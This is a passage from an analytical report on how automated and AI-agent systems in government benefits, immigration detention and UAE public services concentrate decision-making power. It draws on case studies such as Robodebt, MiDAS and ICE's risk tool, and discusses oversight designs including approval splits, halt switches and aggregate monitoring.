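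Central control also has advantages for claimants. Once somebody finds the mistake, the agency can restore the old cutoff as quickly as it changed it, and can use the logs to identify exactly which 40,000 people were affected. Nobody could produce such a list after a bad instruction to 2,000 caseworkers, because each caseworker would have interpreted the instruction differently. An agency may also have a good reason to act quickly. Around the start of 2021, California's unemployment agency screened nearly 10 million pandemic claims for signs of fraud and suspended 1.4 million, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2021). Caseworkers could hardly have examined that many files in time to stop a wave of false claims, if there was one.

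### Coded rules compared with language-model agents

An agency can easily test a numerical cutoff before using it. Because every claim has a stored score, the agency can count exactly how many people a cutoff of 80 would suspend. With a language-model agent, a manager might instead add a sentence to the prompt, such as one telling the agent to treat inconsistent addresses as grounds for suspension. The agency can learn the effect of that sentence only by trying it. If a trial on 1,000 randomly chosen claims produced 60 suspensions, the total for a million claims could plausibly be anywhere between 45,000 and 75,000, from sampling error alone.

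Coded rules also allow a tester to check every combination of facts. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, illustrate this with an invented law on spacecraft crews. A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement, but not on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is always exempt. Write *A* for meeting the basic requirement, *B* for being at least 60, *C* for an orbital mission and *D* for having 1,000 hours. The applicant passes if

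*A* or (*B* and not *C*) or *D*

is true. Four yes-or-no facts give 16 combinations, and a tester can go through all of them in a few minutes. Once the rule is right, the software applies it in the same way every time.

In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues gave the text of the law and the facts about 68 applicants to Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest models. It wrongly rejected seven of them. They asked it ten more times about each of the seven, and it was wrong all 70 times, so taking the majority answer would not have helped. A prompt written to correct these mistakes reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

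When the researchers repeated the test in April, most of the errors had gone, although the model had the same name and the vendor had announced no new version. Another model, GPT-5.4, had improved in the same way, from 96.6 to 100 per cent on a set of insurance cases. These unannounced changes matter more for control than the errors themselves, which newer models may no longer make. An agency that tested its agent in March would have been running a different one in April without approving anything, and the next change might have been for the worse. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that builds a rule engine for this purpose, so they have an interest in the comparison. They say clearly that the engine guarantees only that the software applies the rules as written, not that somebody wrote them correctly.

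Coded rules can be hard to understand too, as the IT experts in the Dutch agencies found. Rystrøm and colleagues note that even a readable rule may look harmless until it is applied to real people. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after six months without work could catch women on maternity leave. But an auditor who suspects such a problem can run the rule on past claims and get a definite answer.

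A prompt is much easier to read and write than code. No programmer has to translate the order, which removes one of the people who might have questioned it. In May 2025, an unauthorized change to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, directed it to give a particular answer on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had bypassed its normal review, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Users noticed within about a day because Grok had posted its replies in public. A benefits agent writes to each tenant privately, so the tenants would have to compare their letters to find a pattern.

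Grok's odd behaviour also suggests that a prompt is a clumsy way to steer a model, since whoever changed it probably did not want the subject to come up in a conversation about business software. Even when the prompt stays the same, a model's decisions vary for reasons that should not matter. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used language models to rewrite real complaints about US financial companies in the styles of people of different ages, education and social class, with instructions to keep the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided what each customer should get. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time.

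At a similar rate, between 26,000 and 63,000 of the housing agency's million claimants might have got a different answer if they had worded their letter differently, about as many as the lower fraud cutoff affects. The comparison is rough, since Priest studied complaints, used some fairly small models and found that a few of the rewrites had altered the facts, although the instability remained in rewrites that passed a check. The differences mostly did not favour one social group over another, and the largest average gap in payments between groups was half a percentage point. But nobody can tell an individual tenant why the agent refused a claim that it would have accepted if it had been worded differently.

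Agencies can combine the two technologies by having the agent read the tenant's letter and fill in the facts, and a coded rule calculate the allowance. This suits rules about dates particularly well, because ordinary code counts days easily. In Huyut's bank, the models often miscounted the 14 days in which a customer could withdraw from a loan, and a second copy of the same model did not catch the mistake. But the agent still makes much of the decision, because once it has recorded that the tenant's son belongs to the household, the rule can only work out the amount.

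### When automation does not concentrate control

Automation gives one person control over many claims only if that person can change a layer alone. In the fraud example, the agency could let the fraud team propose a cutoff, require a separate policy office to approve it, and have a third office install it. The software would process individual claims just as fast, but a new cutoff would need an official from each office. This works best when the offices answer to different superiors. If the same minister can dismiss all three officials, requiring the second and third adds much less protection.

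Many agencies already divide authority in this way when they launch a system. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from German federal, state and municipal agencies. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility could veto a project, and some project teams found the process so adversarial that they scaled back their plans before showing them to these units. Particular events triggered the reviews, such as a new project, a new kind of data or an added feature. The agencies did not generally treat oversight as continuous after approving or deploying a system.

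Six interviews in one country cannot show how common this is. If it is typical, a government could scrutinize a fraud system for months before launch and then let one manager change the cutoff in an afternoon, because a new number is neither a new project nor a new feature. The obvious remedy is to base the requirement for review on how a change affects claimants. An agency could require a second office to approve any change that would alter more than, say, 1 per cent of decisions. Moving the cutoff from 90 to 80 would need approval because it alters 4 per cent. To measure the effect of a change to an agent's prompt, the agency would first have to run the old and new versions on the same sample of claims, which it should do anyway.

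Independent payment authority protects against improper payments better than it protects against improper suspensions. A payments bureau outside the agency, if the law gives it the power, can refuse to release money that looks improper, such as payments to a minister's friends. But it cannot pay a tenant whose claim the agency never sent, so it does little to stop a minister from having an enemy's payments suspended. A government could protect tenants from a bad cutoff by requiring the agency to keep paying the rent until a second office confirms the suspension. Some fraudulent claims would then be paid for longer, which California might have found too expensive in 2021.

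Another design lets AI search for errors but not act on them. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for food benefits in the United States, where states with many payment errors will soon have to pay part of the programme's cost. In the simulation, AI compares the documents in a file with the caseworker's entries and flags any discrepancy, which an experienced staff member checks before the state pays. Under the main assumptions, choosing cases to check by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with these flags. An agency might therefore get much of the saving while a person still makes every correction.

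The result depends on the assumptions that the AI would detect 80 per cent of the errors visible in the files and that 80 per cent of its flags would be right. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that AI's ability to find these errors remains largely unproven, although the cost advantage persisted under a wide range of assumptions. Staff must also have time to review the flags. If the number of flags triples and the number of reviewers does not, somebody has to decide which flags to ignore, and that decision becomes another point of control.

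More rules and approvals do not always make a system safer. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens when a government builds careful checks for its AI systems and then loses power to a successor who wants to abuse them. In the model, standard criteria at first reduce the danger by making violations easier to detect, but beyond some point further standardization mainly helps insiders predict what will pass. The model is not based on data, and written criteria also help courts and claimants, who would otherwise have little to argue with. Still, it gives a reason to prefer the safeguards Peterson recommends, which are to separate the people who evaluate a system from those who deploy it and to provide remedies fast enough to reverse a decision before it does harm. In the housing agency, deciding appeals against suspension within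 two weeks would do more for a tenant than giving the fraud team another page of criteria.

### The powers to change, halt and see

Control over a system includes the power to change it, to halt it, and to see what it is doing. In the housing agency, the fraud manager can change the cutoff, a system administrator can halt the agent by withdrawing its permissions, and an analyst with access to the totals can see the jump in suspensions.

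Halting the agent can protect tenants or harm them. If the administrator withdraws its permission to suspend claims, current recipients keep getting the allowance, but if the administrator withdraws its permission to pay, a million households miss their rent money. An agency therefore needs separate switches for the two, and the one that stops suspensions should be easy to reach. A government can safely give that switch to more people, such as an ombudsman or the head of the appeals office, than it would trust with the switch that stops payments, because someone who can only pause suspensions cannot choose a new group to cut off. They could still obstruct a lawful campaign against fraud, but that risk would be smaller if each pause expired after a few days unless a second office renewed it.

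A change in how claims are suspended is much easier to detect from the monthly total than from individual files. An appeals official who opens one file finds a claimant with a score of 84, a cutoff of 80 and a correct suspension. But if each of a million claims independently had a 2 per cent chance of suspension, the total would normally vary by only about 140 around 20,000, the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98. An increase of 40,000 could not be chance. Anyone who saw the total would know that something had happened, even without access to the model, the prompt or any case files. But if only the fraud team, which made the change, receives the totals, nobody else can see it. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* recounts how journalists first revealed the wrongful suspensions in the British child-benefit case.

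To find out why suspensions have tripled, an investigator needs the instructions and the history of changes to them, including the vendor's instructions and changes. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells US federal agencies to request a vendor's usage policy, summary documentation, user guides and a way to report problems whenever they buy a language model. Agencies can also choose to ask for the vendor's underlying prompts, its content filters and any changes made by a reseller. The guidance aims to keep ideological bias out of the models and does not specifically address benefit decisions. A federal benefits agency could comply with it fully and never see the instructions that the vendor had placed beneath its own. After the Grok incident, xAI began to publish its prompts and let anyone comment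 on changes, which shows that a company can disclose these instructions when it wants to.

Leaders can also lose sight of a system. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that automated administration may take control away from the politicians who are supposed to have it, because it filters what reaches them. Its example is Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, which it says continued long after an office of human caseworkers would have collapsed under the complaints. That is hard to prove, and staff did raise warnings about Robodebt, so the information existed inside the government. But the argument fits the fraud cutoff. If a minister's report gave only the amount of money withheld, and not the number of suspended tenants who turned out to be eligible, the minister would take the 40,000 extra suspensions for a success.

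## Earlier cases in which one software rule decided for everyone

The fraud manager who suspends 40,000 tenants in an afternoon is invented, but governments used simple software in similar ways long before they had AI agents. Australia claimed welfare debts from more than 400,000 people, mostly using one crude formula. Michigan automatically accused tens of thousands of unemployed workers of fraud. In the Netherlands, a risk model played a smaller part in a childcare benefits scandal than people often assume. The US immigration agency came closest to deliberately steering decisions through software. In 2017 it changed the program that advises officers on detention so that the program never recommended release.

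### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a claimant earns each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. Robodebt's software divided the annual total evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the claimant had reported. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her A$26,000 would average A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits, and the government would ask for money back.

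Averaging pay gives the right answer only for people with steady pay, who seldom need unemployment benefits. ANU Reporter quotes Professor Peter Whiteford, who warned about the method in 2017 and remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

The Department of Human Services developed Robodebt, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Officials had previously investigated income mismatches, for example by asking employers for payslips, before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the debt, and some debts dated back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business.

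Before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts based on averaging would not comply with the law, and staff who worked on the cases warned their managers. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years. Claimants who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions. Each decision cancelled or reduced only one person's debt, and the software continued to produce new ones.

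Court cases that threatened the method itself had more effect. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, and it conceded a Federal Court test case brought by one claimant, Deanna Amato. It settled a class action in 2020, though SBS News reports that about 45 per cent of the recipients got less than A$100. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, began only in August 2022. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its finding that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Parliament had set up the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner to catch this sort of failure, and Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, also criticized both offices, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

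### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases in October 2013. The state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan STPP (2024). MiDAS compared what workers and employers had reported and treated discrepancies as fraud. Like Robodebt, it could create a discrepancy by spreading a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. It then automatically imposed large penalties, and the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked its conclusions (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, 2024).

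MiDAS's overall error rate was probably between 70 and 80 per cent, which is very high for a system that could take people's wages. Of about 50,000 fraud findings, a lawyer for the claimants expected courts or the agency to reverse more than 35,000, and the University of Michigan account gives about 40,000 false accusations. News reports often give an error rate of 93 per cent, but that figure comes from a state review of just over 20,000 cases, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that it applies to findings no human had reviewed.

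*Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. That rate should have alerted the agency to the problem. But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice, so many of them could not appeal in time. MiDAS had also searched six years of old claims, and some of the people accused had long since stopped claiming benefits.

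The automatic findings ended in August 2015, the year claimants began to sue, but repairing the damage took far longer. The state settled a federal lawsuit in February 2017 by agreeing to reforms. Bridge Michigan reported that the next day the state took another $196.36 from the pay of Jason Doss, a Detroit-area worker. It had already taken about $14,000 from him and said he owed nearly $70,000 more, almost all of it penalties. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that wrongly accused claimants could receive damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million, though the local radio station Michigan Public noted that the settlement left some of them out. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

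### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch Tax Authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare allowance, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. The authority used a risk model to score applications so that officials could check the most suspicious ones, and the model treated dual nationality as a risk factor, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The model therefore influenced which parents came under suspicion, and did so in a discriminatory way.

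The Tax Authority, not the model, decided what happened to those parents next. It read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare bill could have to repay the whole year's allowance. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Officials also stopped the allowance for whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency, which required no risk score. The parliamentary committee found that an innocent administrative error could set off a fraud investigation, AP reported.

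The legal rule did more of the damage than the software. If the authority had switched off the model and changed nothing else, officials would have picked different parents, perhaps with less bias, and ruined them in the same way. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the amount a parent could not account for, the same parents would have faced an unfair check and, usually, a modest bill. BTW Media's summary of the 2024 parliamentary inquiry similarly describes how political pressure, rigid laws, suspicious officials and compliant courts reinforced one another. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that digitization and staff cuts had also left people with less help in filling in forms, just as stricter laws made mistakes more dangerous.

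No single person ordered this. Members of parliament and the press had demanded a crackdown on fraud, and ministers and officials carried one out. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Tax Authority, wrote in a memo that the agency had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Lawyers, journalists and a few persistent members of parliament brought the story to light in 2018. The government resigned after a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives published *Unprecedented injustice* (2020).

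The number of victims is disputed. The Ministry of Finance paid at least €30,000 each to some 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Officials had also warned about wrongful payments.

### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and detains migrants, has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since 2013. It adds up points for an arrested person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. In its original form, it could recommend release, release on bond (a money deposit), detention without bond, or a decision by a supervisor (Hellerstein, 2020, *Velesaca v. Decker*). A supervisor approves or changes every recommendation, so the program was decision support, and changing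 the software could not by itself detain anyone.

Evans and Koulish, two law and politics scholars, spent years obtaining the scoring rules through records requests and a lawsuit. The government first replied that it had no such records. The documents they eventually received, described in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), show that headquarters had been rewriting the tool long before 2017.

In early 2013, supervisors were changing about a quarter of the tool's recommendations. ICE responded in January 2014 by altering the scoring. A migrant with two recent traffic offences had four points for public safety, which had counted as low risk. Headquarters lowered the limit for low risk to three, so the same person became a medium risk, and the tool left the decision to a supervisor instead of recommending release. A supervisor who wanted to detain that person no longer had to override the tool or explain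 why. Headquarters told field offices in a memo that the changes would bring the tool closer to the decisions supervisors were already making. Boing Boing (2018), drawing on a government review, reports that overrides fell from nearly 22 per cent in the first year to 7.6 per cent after the changes. The drop resulted from the new scoring rather than from supervisors' greater confidence in the tool.

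The next rewrite, in February 2015, carried out President Barack Obama's new enforcement priorities. Anyone who had entered without authorization after 1 January 2014 now got 14 points for flight risk, and nine counted as high. Having a spouse or child who was a US citizen now took off one point instead of three. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone. Evans and Koulish argue that by this stage the score no longer measured risk at all. Some of the changes were lenient, with most traffic offences dropping to zero points. But through each change, lenient or strict, a few people at headquarters altered the advice officers received in every field office.

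On 5 June 2017, under President Donald Trump, ICE removed the recommendation to release from its risk assessment tool. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said ICE did this to match Trump's executive order against "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. ICE did not announce the change, which Reuters revealed in June 2018. An ICE spokesman said staff could still override the tool.

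### Release rates before and after June 2017

Reuters reported that ICE booked more than 43,000 people without a criminal history into detention in 2017, three times as many as the year before. A complaint reproduced in Justia's *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* cites the figure as an immediate effect of the software change. But ICE also arrested many more such people that year, so bookings could have tripled even if officers had released the same proportion as before.

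A later study, *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025), isolates the software's effect much better by comparing decisions shortly before and shortly after 5 June 2017. The people ICE arrested are unlikely to have changed much overnight, so a sudden jump in detention on that date probably came from the new software. The chance of release, including release on bond, fell from around 10 per cent to around 5 per cent nationwide. ICE also changed other parts of the tool that day, including how often it referred cases to a supervisor, which fell by two thirds. Hausman could not tell how much of the effect came from the altered risk scores and how much from the missing recommendation.

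The court filings contain much more dramatic numbers for ICE's New York field office. The figures for the first two periods come from data that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained by suing ICE, and those for the third come from a 2025 court ruling that Newsday reported.

| New York field office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | March 2022 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
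| All cases: released | 16% | under 2% | 0.8% |
| All cases: bond set | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Low-risk cases: released | 40% | 3% | not reported |
| Low-risk cases: bond set | 7% | 1% | not reported |

In New York the share of people who got release or bond fell from 29 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the office had followed the national pattern, the share would have halved to roughly 15 per cent, so the software probably explains only part of the fall. The plaintiffs in the New York case argued that the local office had also adopted an unwritten policy of releasing almost nobody. ICE denied having such a policy. Its deputy director in New York said that officers considered each case, that most of the people they arrested had convictions or pending charges, and that more of the people released across the country were missing their hearings.

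The low-risk rows partly address this, because they leave out people whom the tool rated as dangerous or likely to flee. According to The Intercept (2020), the plaintiffs also argued that the share of people released should have risen after 2017, since ICE was arresting more people who qualified. Judge Alvin Hellerstein found it clearly likely that the policy existed, and in March 2020 he ordered the office to return to its earlier practice. Hausman had analysed the data for the plaintiffs, so the study and the lawsuit are not fully independent, though the figures come from ICE's records.

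ICE accepted that a no-release policy would conflict with immigration law, at least without a formal rule-making process, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. A written order to detain everyone would have been easy to challenge in court, but a change to a program's list of possible recommendations had much the same purpose and stayed out of public view for a year.

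The court order did little. In a December 2020 filing by the NYCLU (2020), the plaintiffs told the judge that ICE was still using the 2017 version of the tool, and that ICE's own witness had testified that the agency had not changed any policy to comply. A settlement in March 2022 required officers to consider release in every case, record their reasons and report to the plaintiffs' lawyers. In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE had violated the settlement. His new order extends the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

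### What officers did with the power to override

People at ICE kept the final say over detention, but they mostly did not resist a change in the software. After June 2017 the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, yet officers rejected its advice only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. In one study of criminal bail that Hausman cites, judges rejected more than half of a tool's recommendations to detain. Judges are independent, while ICE officers answer to supervisors, and this difference may matter more than the design of the software.

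But the officers already leaned towards detention. Before the change, they rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain, so the 2017 version removed advice that many of them disliked. The case shows that headquarters could use software to push staff further in a direction they already favoured. It is much weaker evidence about staff who object to an order. If a future government changed the software to make the same officers release more people, they might resist much more.

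### Error, policy and what ended each scheme

| Case | Human step removed or weakened | In use | People affected | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officials who checked income before claiming a debt | July 2015 to November 2019 | More than 400,000 | The government gave way as it faced defeat in court |
| MiDAS | Staff who confirmed fraud before a penalty | October 2013 to August 2015 | About 40,000 wrongly accused | The state stopped it in the year claimants sued |
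| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials stayed, but allowed parents little leeway | Harsh repayment orders for over a decade, until 2019 | Tens of thousands; the number is disputed | Journalists, members of parliament and a change of view by the top administrative court |
| Risk Classification Assessment | Officers lost a recommendation to release | From June 2017; still in use in December 2020 | Chance of release halved nationally | No clear end; ICE broke a court settlement in New York |

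Robodebt and MiDAS produced wrong answers, whereas the detention tool did what ICE wanted. Political choices still kept Robodebt and MiDAS going. The Australian government had legal advice against averaging before it started, and it chose to continue after 2016. The difference between wrong answers and intended ones matters most to the people affected. An Australian with old payslips could prove that a debt was false, but a detained migrant cannot prove that the program should have recommended release, because no fact about the migrant caused it to stop recommending release.

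Staff warnings did not stop the software's use in any of the four cases. Officials in Australia and the Netherlands objected in writing, but their superiors ignored the objections. Inquiries later used these documents to show what the superiors had known. This was weaker protection than David Lebryk's emails gave at the US Treasury, where reporters had the emails within days.

Individual appeals also failed as a warning, even where claimants nearly always won. If one person in ten appeals and every appeal succeeds, the agency still collects from the other nine, and nothing forces it to change the rule. Lawsuits against the rule itself worked better, probably because a loss would have ended the whole scheme. But they came late and needed outside money. Unions, legal-aid lawyers and civil-liberties groups brought them. Legislators mostly investigated only afterwards, and in the Netherlands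 they had helped cause the problem. The legal reforms that followed focused on giving people explanations and human review.

### Limits of these cases as evidence about seizures of power

No leader used any of these systems to stay in office. The people the systems harmed were poor, unemployed or foreign, and had little political influence. A government that used the same methods against opposition politicians, judges or newspaper owners would face people who notice quickly and can afford lawyers. It might give up sooner, or it might move against the courts first, and we cannot tell which from past cases of welfare debts.

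The four cases are also ones that came to light. MiDAS and Robodebt sent letters to huge numbers of people who knew they had done nothing wrong, which made the errors hard to hide. The change to the detention tool involved no such letters, and it stayed hidden for a year even though many officers across the country used the tool. A subtler change, such as a few extra points for people from certain towns, might never have surfaced. Researchers cannot count the cases that nobody discovered, so these four probably make software steering look easier to detect than it is.

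These cases also do not show that software was necessary. The IRS's Special Service Staff kept files on thousands of Americans using clerks and paper, and Dutch officials halted payments to groups of parents based on their own suspicions. Software made Robodebt and MiDAS much larger than a staffed office could have managed. At ICE, software made a change of policy quicker and harder to see. The agency now also has newer platforms for choosing whom to arrest.

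The New York figures also fit badly with the idea of one leader steering an agency through its software, because whatever kept people in detention there continued after the president who first asked for it had left office. Trump was not president for most of the period between March 2022 and February 2025, yet the New York office released an even smaller share of people than it had in his first term. In the 14 months to February 2025, it released one person and offered bond to nobody, according to the plaintiffs' figures in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

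## Government AI agents with authority to decide or act since 2024

Robodebt and the ICE detention tool applied fixed rules that people had written. Since 2024 governments have announced AI agents with much wider powers, though many do less than the announcements promised or do not exist yet. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) set out to move half of its federal government to AI agents within two years. The first four agents, launched a month later, mostly help officials do their existing jobs.

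### Four grades of authority

Governments use the word "agent" for systems with very different powers. A system that *drafts* produces text or collects facts, and an official works out the answer. One that *recommends* proposes an outcome, such as cancelling a contract, and an official chooses whether to adopt it. One that *decides subject to a signature* produces a finished decision that takes effect once an official approves it. One that *decides and executes* issues the permit or pays the money itself, and people see the case only if the software refers it to them or somebody complains.

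An official who disagrees with a recommendation can ignore it. Rejecting a finished decision takes more effort, because the official has to send it back or rewrite it while other cases wait. Officials may also sign decisions without reading them. A single system can have two grades of authority, for instance if it approves simple applications on its own and passes doubtful ones to staff.

### The UAE's target and how ministers are rated on it

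The hereditary rulers of the UAE's seven emirates choose the federal president, and the half-elected Federal National Council can advise the government but cannot block its decisions. In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced a programme to move 50 per cent of government sectors and services to agentic AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He also said the government would assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the technology, their speed and their mastery of AI tools.

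In May the Cabinet told every ministry and federal entity to form a team under its minister or head. These teams set targets and choose the indicators used to judge progress (Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). In June the government gave 50 federal entities 90 days to each select, design and begin an agentic service (Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*). The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have set a higher target of 75 per cent and offer awards to staff who build effective agents (Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*).

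These arrangements give ministers a reason to be generous in counting what AI agents do. A minister whose rating depends on adoption also leads the team that picks the indicators. Al Hammadi's *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* describes a self-assessment mechanism for deciding whether a system qualifies as agentic. Services and operations are also hard to count, since renewing a passport could be one service or a dozen operations. A ministry might reach 50 per cent by automating many small tasks while leaving every important one to its staff.

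The official wording has also become less ambitious. Soon after the launch, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* described models that would execute tasks and make decisions independently. On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a full strategy whose target was a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI", according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). That target is much easier to meet, because a system that looks up information for a clerk would fit the description. The change may only reflect translation or the drafting of a press release.

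Rating ministers on speed also has a drawback, because an Emirati official who asks for another month of testing could lower the minister's rating. In the German agencies described earlier, by contrast, data-protection and cybersecurity units could veto a project.

### What runs in the UAE today

The UAE launched its first four federal agents on 20 May 2026, at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials. The procurement agent supports purchasing teams, and the tax-auditing agent is meant to improve how staff verify data and review returns, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). The "customer happiness" agent finds information for the employees who answer the public. The fourth manages IT services and helps technical teams, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, so it may act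 on the government's own computers. The other three, as described, draft or recommend, and neither account suggests that they can award a contract or issue a tax bill.

Much of the rest of the programme was still in preparation in the autumn. The first phase trained staff and surveyed services to set priorities, and a ministerial council did not approve the ministries' proposed projects for implementation until September, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates federal government AI*. The best-known product, an assistant called Mira, opens to the public in March 2027. It will start with services such as residency, identity documents and passport renewals, and the government wants every federal service on it by the end of that year. *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026) reports that Mira will prepare documents for people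 and process requirements before they ask. It is unclear whether Mira will also decide their applications.

Some ministries have adopted AI on their own. The industry ministry has cut the time for a transaction from five days to five minutes, according to Rasheed (2026), in *UAE revolutionises industrial transactions with AI*. It expects to save 14,600 working hours a year, about the work of eight full-time employees. The faster service probably matters more to investors than the lost jobs do to the ministry. The emirate of Dubai, which has its own government, approved 93 agents in November 2026 and expects them to free 812,000 working hours (Saseendran (2026), in *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*). Dubai also plans a system that would read architects' drawings, check them against the building code and issue the permit without human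 intervention. The system had yet to be developed when Dubai Media Office announced the project in *Dubai redefines the future of building permits with an AI system*.

The clearest case of software that decides and executes is at the UAE's labour ministry, and it is older than the national programme. The Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MoHRE) completed about 13 million transactions without human intervention between January and 10 December 2025, or about 38,000 a day (MoHRE, 2025). They included nearly 900,000 work-permit quotas that the ministry granted to companies before they asked. The wait for a quota has fallen from ten days to one second. The ministry's systems also issue, amend and cancel work permits and contracts without human involvement, according to Gulf News' *UAE's MoHRE accelerates digital transformation with AI-driven work permit services*.

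The ministry's total combines automation with AI, so it does not show how much an agent did. An ordinary formula could set a quota in one second, much as Norway's computers calculate the housing allowance. The ministry does use an AI agent in Eye, a system that checks the photos, passports and academic certificates submitted with permit applications. When Eye launched, MoHRE (2025) said people would need to step in only in exceptional cases. Older automated offices left this kind of checking to caseworkers.

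A work-permit quota limits how many people a company can hire, so whoever sets the quota formula has leverage over much of the private sector. An official could shrink the quota of an industry or a group of companies by changing a few numbers, without needing a clerk to turn any employer away. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but the affected employers would find it hard to tell a hostile change from a routine one.

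### What Emirati officials keep

*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that "Human leads, AI enables" was the guiding principle at an August 2026 workshop for more than 100 federal officials. The principle does not specify who leads what, but The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) says that officials set priorities, establish the rules for governing agents and exercise judgement over consequential matters. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, took a stricter position in January 2026, before the programme began. She said in UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) that AI may inform decisions, but "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human".

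The labour ministry's practice is hard to reconcile with that principle. Cancelling a work permit is consequential for a foreign worker, whose right to stay in the country usually depends on having a job. If software can cancel a permit without human involvement, either the government does not consider the cancellation consequential or it allows exceptions to the principle. The practice may usually be harmless, since employers and workers themselves request most cancellations when a job ends. But the principle protects people only if someone writes down which decisions it covers.

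The UAE government has also brought AI into lawmaking. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*, the Cabinet approved a system in April 2025 that tracks the effects of laws and recommends changes. The Cabinet expected to draft and enact laws up to 70 per cent faster as a result. People still enact the laws that the system drafts, and Al Hammadi promised full human oversight of the system.

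### FedAI as a shared control point

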